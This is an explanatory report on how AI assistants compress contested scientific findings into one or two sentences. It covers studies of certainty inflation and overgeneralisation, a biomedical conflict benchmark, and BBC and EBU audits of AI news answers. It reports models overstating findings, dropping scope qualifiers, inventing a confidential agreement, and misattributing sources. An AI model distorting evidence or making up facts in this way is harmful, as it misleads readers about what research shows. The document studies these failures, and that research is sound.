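# How AI assistants should summarise contested science in one or two sentences

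## What makes a scientific dispute hard to summarise in one or two sentences?

A short summary of any scientific result can contain a mistake, but a summary of a disputed result can also mislead when every word is true. The reader needs some idea of how certain the result is, whom it applies to and what other researchers think of it, and one or two sentences rarely have room for all of that.

### Where people meet very short summaries

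Notifications leave the least room for a summary. Apple's iPhone software can summarise several alerts from one news app in a single sentence, as Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26* describes. Apple withdrew the feature for news in January 2025, after it produced false BBC headlines, and later restored it with a warning. Users who switch it on see red text that reads "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines," according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Google brought AI notification summaries to its Pixel phones in November 2025. Watches have even less room for text, and Google extended the summaries to Pixel watches a year later, as Mehta (2026) reported in *Pixel's Notification Summaries are coming to the Pixel Watch 3 and newer*.

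Search engines reach far more people. In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) notes that the rise may mean more summaries, more people noticing them, or both. Results from abroad are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United Kingdom. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of the survey's respondents had seen or used an AI-generated search answer in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news.

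Chatbots and voice assistants also give one-line replies when a user asks for them or when the device has to read the reply aloud. Simon reports that 51% of respondents in the six countries with earlier data use a standalone chatbot every week, but only 9% use one for news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on its larger annual survey of 48 markets, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025. According to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and 34% of people who use chatbots for news each week ask for summaries. Only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news.

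A missing caveat can do harm even when the original is a click away, because many people do not click. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), only a third of those who saw AI search answers said they consistently follow the links, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Among people who get news from chatbots, 42% say they click through always or often, but these are self-reports, and people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. Google also switches its AI answers off for many searches about breaking news but leaves them on for more contextual questions, which usually include questions like "Does this supplement work?"

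These surveys all count news or searches in general, so they don't show how many of the summaries concerned science, let alone disputed science.

### The parts of a finding

An invented example will help with the vocabulary. Suppose that a news story contains this passage of 59 words about a drug that does not exist:

> In a 12-week trial of 84 adults over 60 with mild insomnia, those taking somnarel fell asleep on average 17 minutes sooner than those taking a placebo, which suggests that the drug may help older people sleep. A second team reanalysed the data, included the 19 participants who had dropped out, and found no difference between the groups.

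| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | Any statement that limits what a finding shows, such as its population, its certainty or its status | "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults" |
| Hedge | A word that lowers the certainty of a claim | "may", in "it may help older people sleep" |
| Scope qualifier | Words that mark where a finding holds | "over 60 with mild insomnia" |
| Generic statement | A claim about a whole category, with no quantity or limit | "Somnarel helps people sleep" |
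| Pushback | Published objections to a finding by other researchers, including failed replications and reanalyses | "A second team reanalysed the data … and found no difference" |

Hedges and scope qualifiers are both caveats, but a writer can drop one and keep the other. "Somnarel helps people over 60 with mild insomnia" omits the hedge "may", while "Somnarel may help people sleep" omits who was studied. Omitting both leaves a generic statement, "Somnarel helps people sleep", which is shorter and smoother than any summary the trial supports.

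Hedges are easy to lose because they are so short. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation for something visible on a chest X-ray. A language model paraphrased the sentence and presented the disease as the explanation. The topic and the diagnosis were the same in both versions, so a check for factual overlap might well have passed the paraphrase. A doctor who relied on it could have begun treating the wrong illness. In some of the paper's tests, around 75% of the rewritten sentences differed from the source in how certain they sounded.

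### Four situations that people call "disputed"

Pushback is harder to compress than a hedge, partly because the word "disputed" covers situations that have little in common.

Sometimes all but a few experts agree. Virologists have long accepted that HIV causes AIDS, but a handful of scientists, most famously the biologist Peter Duesberg, have denied it. The sentence "scientists disagree about whether HIV causes AIDS" is literally true, but it would badly mislead anyone new to the question.

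When experts are still divided, a summary can fairly say that "scientists disagree." Physicists, for example, agree on the equations of quantum mechanics and the predictions that follow from them, but they disagree about what the equations imply about the world, and several interpretations have serious defenders.

Another kind of dispute starts with a new claim that later work challenges. In 2023 a team in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, and within weeks other laboratories had tried to reproduce the result and failed. This was one striking claim followed by a run of evidence against it, rather than a field divided into two camps. Readers most needed to know the order of events and how far the checking had got. The somnarel dispute is similar but at an earlier stage, with a single reanalysis and no new trial.

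The last situation is an apparent conflict, in which findings seem opposed but differences in study conditions explain why. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, built a set of 3,602 questions, each paired with two to four abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and sorted them by how the abstracts relate. One question is how oxidised LDL, a damaged form of "bad" cholesterol, affects cytochrome c, a protein involved in cell death. A study of muscle cells from the human aorta found that more of the protein was released, while a study of monocytic cells, which are related to white blood cells, suggested the opposite. Both can be right because the cells are different, so a summary that said the studies disagree would be wrong.

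In a substantive conflict, the findings contradict each other and the available evidence does not reconcile them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of ANP, a heart hormone, and renin, a kidney enzyme. Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin, and other rat studies report that ANP inhibits it. Neither a difference in species nor anything else in the abstracts explains the disagreement.

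The label therefore depends on what the summariser has read. A substantive conflict can become an apparent one once somebody identifies the condition that separates the two sets of results, and a model given only abstracts may lack the detail to tell which kind it is. The annotation scheme of *BioDivergence* (2026), another collection of biomedical claims, has a category for pairs that look contradictory but in which one or both claims lack the methodological detail needed to judge. This category is separate from those for contradictions with a known contextual cause and for unresolved controversies.

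Findings can be in substantive conflict whether or not the weight of evidence favours one side. Experts are divided in a live split, but they may already have made up their minds about a failed replication that nobody has yet explained, and both count as substantive conflicts. A summariser must therefore judge whether the findings really oppose each other and, if they do, how lopsided the opposition is. Current models are unreliable at the first judgement. On average, the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested labelled 34.9% of substantive conflicts as merely apparent, and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as no conflict. These were the most common mistakes, and both made the evidence look more consistent than it was.

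### What twenty words leave out

Suppose now that the somnarel passage has to fit a notification of at most 20 words. One attempt keeps the result and the scope:

> Adults over 60 with mild insomnia fell asleep 17 minutes sooner on somnarel than on placebo in a 12-week trial.

That is exactly 20 words, and every one of them is accurate. A reader would have no inkling that anyone had challenged the result. A second attempt makes room for the hedge and the pushback by giving up the scope:

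> Somnarel may help people fall asleep 17 minutes sooner, but a reanalysis of the same trial found no difference.

Now a healthy thirty-year-old may take the news to be about her. With some squeezing, a writer can touch on all four elements (result, scope, certainty and objection):

> Somnarel may speed sleep in over-60s with mild insomnia; a reanalysis including dropouts found no difference.

This is the best of the three, with a few words to spare, but it omits the size of the effect, the length of the trial and the number of people in it. The dispute is about whether to count dropouts, yet the words "including dropouts" will mean little to most readers. Statisticians who work on trials generally prefer an analysis that counts everyone who enrolled, because the people who leave early may be the ones whom the drug did not help. On that view the reanalysis is probably the sounder of the two,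 but the summary has no room to explain why. It may be possible to mention everything within the limit, but it is very hard to also convey how much weight each part deserves.

### False certainty and false balance

A short summary of a dispute can err in two opposite ways. False certainty means presenting a finding as more settled than the evidence makes it, as the first somnarel summary does by leaving out the reanalysis. False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. The third summary tends towards false balance because it presents two analyses as if choosing between them were a matter of taste, and readers may conclude that the experts are evenly split.

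In a one- or two-sentence summary, the quickest way to avoid false certainty tends to create false balance, and vice versa. If a writer adds an objection without indicating how strong it is, it looks as strong as the claim it opposes. Cutting the objection or naming a winner avoids that problem but can overstate the evidence. For example, "Somnarel does not help older people sleep" claims too much, because a trial of 84 people can easily miss a modest effect.

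A similar trade-off appears when researchers push models towards a verdict. For the substantive conflicts in their test, Zhang and colleagues kept only questions on which expert reviewers judged one conclusion clearly better supported. They then told each model that the conflict was substantive and asked it to state a principal conclusion and keep the opposing findings as limitations. Even so, the models' conclusions matched the reviewers' on only 4% to 34% of these questions, depending on the model. Of the answers that failed, 69% committed to no principal conclusion. The instruction raised the share of answers that made a justified choice from 6.3% to 17.1%. But the share whose claims the abstracts supported fell by 3.8 percentage points, and the share that stayed consistent from conclusion to limitations fell by 6 points. Some models backed their choice with unsupported reasons or reversed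 it later in the answer.

These numbers have limits. The main conclusions could run to about 60 words, three times the length of a notification. The scoring also counted a refusal to choose as a failure, because the questions had been picked to have a better-supported side. In a dispute where neither side is better supported, the same refusal could be the right answer. The reviewers' choices are also debatable. Of the failures by Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest model tested, 42% were conclusions that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers did not prefer.

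Belem and colleagues found that most models they tested were more likely to raise the certainty of a claim than to lower it, while the models in the conflict benchmark mostly avoided taking a position. The difference in task probably explains this. The rewriting tests gave a model one sentence and nothing to set against the claim, while the benchmark gave it several abstracts that contradicted one another. If that is right, the same assistant may overstate a disputed finding when it sees only the original paper, and avoid taking a position once it has also seen the criticism. A general instruction to be more cautious, or more decisive, would then help in one case and do harm in the other.

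## How do models change the certainty and scope of findings, and is the word limit to blame?

Language models often make a finding sound more certain than the source does, and they often drop the words that limit where it holds. They do both even when nobody asks for a shorter text, so a word limit cannot be the whole cause. A tight limit probably does more harm to scope qualifiers and objections, which take several words each, than to hedges, which usually take one.

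### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues use the term certainty distortion for any change in how certain a claim sounds after a model rewrites it. They write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the original text x_o with the model's version x_M:

> δ(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original (certainty inflation), and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The distortion rate for a set of texts is the share of pairs with a nonzero δ, so it measures how often certainty changes but not by how much.

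There is no direct way to measure c(x). Older tools, small language models trained on human ratings, score each text separately and were too insensitive to differences in wording. One gave 0.997 to a sentence whose findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version whose findings "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore used an LLM judge, a large language model that scores another model's output, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The judge receives the original and the rewrite, labelled only Text A and Text B, and picks the one that presents the main finding more confidently, rating the difference as clear or slight. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers differ only in strength, the milder one counts, and if they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie. Scores run from −2, where the original is clearly more certain, to +2, where the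 rewrite is.

In one example from the tests on chest X-ray reports, a model paraphrased "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" as "The heart is a normal size," and the judge scored the change at +2. The paraphrase dropped the hedge "appears" and the word "top", which to a doctor means that the heart is at the upper end of the normal range. The paraphrase therefore lost part of the finding as well as the doubt.

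To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 20 pairs each from a pool of 240. People agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's answer better than a randomly chosen person would, but a sensible reader may still see no change in any given pair.

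In an early trial, the researchers also gave the judge 100 pairs written to be equally certain, and it still reported a difference in 13 of them, nine upward and four downward. They later changed the prompt, but some of the distortion in their results is probably noise, and perhaps a little of the upward lean is too.

### How often certainty changes

The main tests used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would, and either paraphrased each X-ray sentence or put it into plain language for a patient. Every output was one sentence, and the findings averaged 29 words, so the models had little need to cut anything.

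The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed. The last two columns give the number of increases for every decrease.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
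| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Not every model leaned towards higher certainty. On scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often, and on X-rays Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

The researchers compared equal numbers of very certain and very uncertain findings, because a heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain, and a tendency to raise certainty might therefore only reflect hedged sources. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the uncertain findings and lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about a fifth of the findings that were already stated confidently.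 In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

Most of the shifts were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge had marked as clearly different, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still had more increases than decreases. These lower rates are probably the better guide to how often a rewrite would seriously mislead a reader.

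### Larger models and repeated rewriting

The five models in the table are mostly small or cheap, so the researchers also ran two of the tasks on larger ones. Anthropic's models improved with size on news rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of findings in 74.8% of rewrites, Sonnet 4.6 in 66.8% and Opus 4.7 in 55.7%. Google's rate fell less, from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's hardly changed, from 44.3% for GPT-5.4 nano to 46.1% for the full GPT-5.4.

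OpenAI's total held steady, but the direction of the changes shifted. The full GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%, so it understated findings about twice as often as it overstated them. Understatement also misleads readers, for example by telling them that a well-established result "may" be true. Model size made no consistent difference on X-ray paraphrases.

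The researchers ran all these tests between March and May 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The results for size were mixed, which is a reason not to assume that the newer models behave better or worse.

Text on the internet may also pass through more than one model, for example when an assistant summarises an article that another model helped to write. To simulate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output for up to five rounds. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. For X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising, and the share of sentences in which Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later rounds the effusions "may be present", and by the end they "are present". The X-ray sentences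 had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the findings, so the models had more hedges to remove, though the researchers do not claim to have shown that this caused the difference.

### When the claim gets broader

A summary can keep every hedge and still apply a finding to too many people. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

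Two coders checked the conclusions of each text for generic statements, the present tense ("the drug reduces pain" where the paper had "reduced"), and recommendations, such as advice that doctors should use a treatment. A text with any of these counted as generalised, and a summary counted as overgeneralised if it had at least one and its source had none. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 texts and mostly agreed with the other two (kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.79 and 0.95).

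One of the studies tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period.

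A summary can broaden a finding's scope while stating it with less certainty. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The judge in the certainty study might well mark this summary as more cautious than the source because of the added hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee count it as an overgeneralisation because it changes the past tense to the present. A test that checks only scope or only certainty will miss errors in the other.

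The next table covers the 100 medical abstracts, which all ten models summarised. It shows how many texts out of 100 had a generalised conclusion, first when the researchers just asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
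| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The paper's figure for Llama 3.3, 39 times that of the original abstracts, is a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). In percentages, the rise is from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times.

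The paper describes Claude as the exception because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That reading is generous, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts contained, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064) in a sample of 100. Claude's numbers also rose with each version. The paper's claim that newer models did worse fits most of the table, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the main exception. But even the newest of these models date from early 2025 and are now several generations old.

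Asking for accuracy backfired, nearly doubling the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's figure rose from 46 to 87, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test this explanation. The wording of the request clearly matters, since a more specific instruction to preserve certainty reduced but did not eliminate distortion in the later study.

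The two studies also disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In the 2025 study, a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, and the researchers recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. The studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right, but lowering the temperature is not a safe general remedy.

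Choosing a model by its reputation is not safe either. The 2025 paper recommends Claude for summarising science, but a year later Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the two highest distortion rates on news rewriting.

### Does a broader summary misreport the study?

The 2025 paper also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts describe new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were no more likely to generalise than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by the three models tested on full articles (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as in the experts' summaries.

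Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the paper, accepts these counts but doubts that they matter much. His strongest objection is that the coding detects changes in wording, whether or not the broader claim is wrong. This is correct, and the paper acknowledges it. One of its examples is a DeepSeek summary of a weight-loss surgery study. The summary keeps the patients, the comparison group and the cautious word "associated", and changes little except "was" to "is". It counts as much in the totals as the dulaglutide summary, which is far more misleading.

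He is also right that the human comparison is narrow. Specialists who write for doctors are unusually careful, and models might look better next to newspapers or university press offices, which have a record of exaggerating too. Peters and Chin-Yee concede this as well.

Another objection, that measuring a summary against the abstract makes ordinary interpretation look like error, is weaker because the models also generalised more than their sources when they summarised full articles. The odds of doing so were 6.7 times as high for full articles. Grawitch, who raises the objection, argues that an abstract is the most cautious part of a paper, and that readers want a summary to include some of the interpretation that authors leave for the discussion section. But full articles include that section, and a reader who asks what a study found can't tell which part of the answer came from the study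 and which part the model added.

Grawitch also asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise the paper itself, using its three prompts, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal. With one article and two models, it shows only that the old rates may not apply to newer systems.

How much a change of wording matters depends partly on how people understand it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) presented 18 real findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. Each finding appeared as a generic statement ("Statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the finding applied, using a five-point scale. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times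 each.

Across all respondents, including models, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and a hedge lowered it by 0.30. Both effects are modest, but they are in the direction the 2025 coding assumes. Grawitch may be right that changing "reduced" to "reduces" is not a factual error, but readers do interpret the claim somewhat more broadly. Laypeople also interpreted the generic statements more broadly than experts did, by about a third of a point compared with psychologists and half a point compared with biomedical researchers. A scientist may therefore write a generic statement and wrongly expect readers to infer its limits.

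The models rated generic statements as even broader and more credible than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher for breadth and 1.05 points higher for credibility, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 and 0.69 points higher. Peters and colleagues then asked how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people asked, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of its answers, often explaining that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use.

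A model's answer to a survey is weak evidence of how it writes. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did, but an earlier DeepSeek model generalised freely when asked to summarise. Still, ChatGPT-5's answers suggest that at least one widely used model treats a missing caveat as an improvement in clarity.

### When the source already overstates the result

Both main studies compare summaries only with their sources, so neither can detect when a summary faithfully repeats an overconfident source. This matters because assistants often have access only to a paper's abstract, with the full text behind a paywall.

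In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate how strongly articles from eight MDPI journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 10. The discussion was the weakest of the three in six of the journals, and the sections were about equal in the other two, which cover the humanities and social science. If these ratings are right, Grawitch is often wrong to describe the abstract as the cautious part of a paper, at least in how strongly it states the main claim. But the ratings come from one model, and Thelwall chose not to compare them with human ratings because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text. People might not notice the same difference.

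Abstracts may also be losing their hedges. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares 44,946 papers submitted to four leading conferences on machine learning and language processing before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the abstracts, words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" stayed at the same level. Jang and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with AI editing that removes hedges without adding assertive language.

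That explanation is plausible but not established, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes in a fast-growing field. Thelwall cites an earlier count of 2,652 articles in *Science*, which found that hedges were already declining between 1997 and 2021. If AI editing has added to the decline, an assistant that summarises a recent abstract may be overstating findings that AI editing had already overstated.

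### Is the word limit to blame?

Shortening a text seems to contribute to the problem. Belem and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and found that rewrites were more likely to raise certainty when they were shorter relative to the original, as we would expect if language models save space by cutting hedges. But asking for a news style still had a strong effect after the researchers controlled for length and closeness in meaning.

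They also looked only at rewrites within one word of the original length. In the news task, several models raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of these rewrites. The overall rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 (49.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (48.6%) were similar, so keeping the length constant hardly helped for models like these. The 2025 results also suggest that brevity isn't the only cause, because most models overgeneralised in response to the plain request, which set no word limit.

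These checks involved turning one 29-word sentence into another, which is very different from condensing a whole abstract into a notification. The nearest test in the certainty study used 500 abstracts with an average length of 246 words, which the models either paraphrased in full or summarised in a single sentence. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original, and there were between 3 and 11 increases for every decrease. Changes were less common than for single sentences, but they leaned much more strongly towards greater certainty. The results don't show whether compression caused this, because they combine the full paraphrases with the one-sentence summaries. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human readers either. It also compares only claims that appear in both texts, so the score does not change if a summary leaves out a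 sentence about the study's limitations.

Jang and colleagues had models write both an abstract and a one-line summary of each paper, then used a classifier to check whether the two were consistent. The papers' own authors had written one-line summaries averaging 20 words, which is about the length considered here. For the five models they report, the one-line summary contradicted the model's own abstract in at most 0.4% of cases, so outright contradiction is rare even at this length. But a low rate of contradiction doesn't show that the summaries kept the caveats. For example, "Somnarel helps people sleep" does not contradict an abstract about 84 older adults with mild insomnia.

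The clearest evidence that asking for brevity can do harm comes from a different task, answering misleading questions. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models such questions in *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard. One question, based on satirical news, asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. A model answered Italy and made up a confidential agreement to support this. Some of the general instructions told models only to answer questions, while others told them to be brief. Telling models to be brief made 11 of the 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

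A good answer to a question with a false premise has to reject the premise, explain why it is false and give the right information, which takes space. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, gives this as the likely reason models failed when told to be brief, though the study did not test it directly.

Phare tested models without giving them a source text, so its results apply more directly to search engines and voice assistants than to summaries, where a model can take the caveats from the paper. For example, a user might ask, "Why does somnarel help older people sleep?" The question assumes the disputed finding, so to answer honestly, a model has to mention the reanalysis before it explains anything. Under a tight word limit, it may well just explain how the drug works.

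Word counts suggest that a word limit threatens details of scope and opposing evidence more than hedges. "Somnarel may help" is only one word longer than "somnarel helps", and "suggests" takes no more room than "shows", so a limit is a poor excuse for inflating certainty. But "in adults over 60 with mild insomnia" and "a reanalysis including dropouts found no difference" take seven words each, more than a third of a 20-word notification. No writer could keep every caveat of that length, so the limit does cause some loss of scope and opposing evidence. This is only arithmetic, and a proper test would give one model the same papers with limits of, say, 20, 60 and 200 words and record which caveats it kept at each length.

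### Habits from journalism and from training

If length explains only part of the inflation, the rest must come from how models have learned to write. They may have picked up the habits of science journalism from news stories in their training data. Asking the models to write like a *New York Times* journalist increased distortion in all five, by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 5 to 15 points for the others. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could help wounds to regenerate. Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase.

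Imitation of journalists cannot fully explain the models' changes in certainty, because the models made such changes more often than journalists did. Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on real news sentences about the same results, and certainty differed from the paper in 23.9% of cases, compared with at least 44.3% for each of the five models. The comparison is rough, since the journalists could draw on the whole paper and were not asked to rewrite a particular sentence. The models may have learned an exaggerated version of the journalists' style, but they also distorted certainty in plain paraphrases, when they were not asked for journalism.

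Another possible cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that human raters like best. If raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones, the model learns to write that way. Peters and Chin-Yee favour this explanation. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, generalised less than most of the other new models, and they suggest that it had been through less preference training. This is weak evidence, because a model released as a preview can still have had plenty of preference training.

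Better evidence comes from research on question answering, where models favoured confident wording only after preference training, and where the automated raters that developers use also gave lower scores to expressions of doubt. ChatGPT-5's defence of the bare generic statement fits the same pattern. The large differences between companies also suggest that training choices play a part, since their models were presumably trained on much of the same journalism. But none of this research examined rewriting. A direct test would give one model the same paraphrasing task before and after its preference training.

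Belem and colleagues asked each model whether it agreed with the findings and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. They found almost no relationship (a correlation of about −0.1), which casts doubt on another explanation for the changes, that models strengthen claims they already accept and weaken the ones they reject. A model that takes no position on whether a new drug works may therefore be just as likely to overstate the trial's results as one that does.

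## What have audits of AI news and health answers found?

In audits of AI assistants, reviewers have found serious faults in about a fifth to a half of answers to questions about news and health. These audits are closer to everyday use than the laboratory tests of rewriting, because they test finished products, most of which search the web for their own sources, and people grade the answers. But most of the answers were much longer than a notification, and few concerned disputed science.

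### The BBC's first audit

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity 100 questions about the news, with instructions to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, context, separation of opinion from fact, treatment of BBC material, and editorialisation (adding value judgements that the source does not contain). They found significant problems in 51% of the answers and at least minor ones in about 90% (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

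Britain's National Health Service (NHS) recommends vaping to smokers who want to quit, but Gemini said in one answer that the NHS advises people not to start vaping and recommends other methods to those smokers. Gemini may have applied advice meant for non-smokers to everyone. It also wrote that each individual must decide whether Lucy Letby, a British nurse who had been convicted of murdering babies, is innocent or guilty. That sentence did not mention the verdict.

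The BBC also criticised the short conclusions that assistants often add to the end of an answer, which rarely cite a source and can mislead or take sides on sensitive topics. Tobitt quotes Copilot's statement that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time, had offered voters "a comprehensive plan". These conclusions are the part of a long answer most like a one-line summary, so the criticism is more important here than it was in the audit, where it was a small part.

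### The 22-broadcaster audit

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then repeated the test on a larger scale. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty. Without being told which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to local questions. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

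The table gives the percentage of answers to the shared questions that had each kind of problem. Every column counts only significant problems, except the fourth, which also includes minor ones.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Missing context | Missing context, including minor cases | Opinion as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 10 | 39 | 8 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 23 | 60 | 6 |
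| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 13 | 44 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 10 | 36 | 6 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 14 | 45 | 6 |

The journalists also found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants.

Gemini's citations account for much of the overall 45%. Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with a significant sourcing problem, and without it the overall figure would fall to about 34%. It often named a broadcaster as its source and then linked to another source or to nothing. The EBU suspects that its prompt encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material. A bad citation makes an answer harder to check, but the answer can still describe the evidence correctly.

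Copilot had the most trouble with context, and journalists in several countries noticed that it also wrote the shortest answers. Sweden's SVT thought the short answers probably explained the trouble with context. Copilot was better than its rivals at quoting people, with significant errors in only 4% of the answers that contained a quotation, compared with 12% overall. We would expect both results if shorter answers leave less room for mistakes and for explanations. But Copilot differs from the other products in more than length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

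The share of answers rated as having a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and the EBU accepts that differences in how graders applied the scale probably explain some of this variation.

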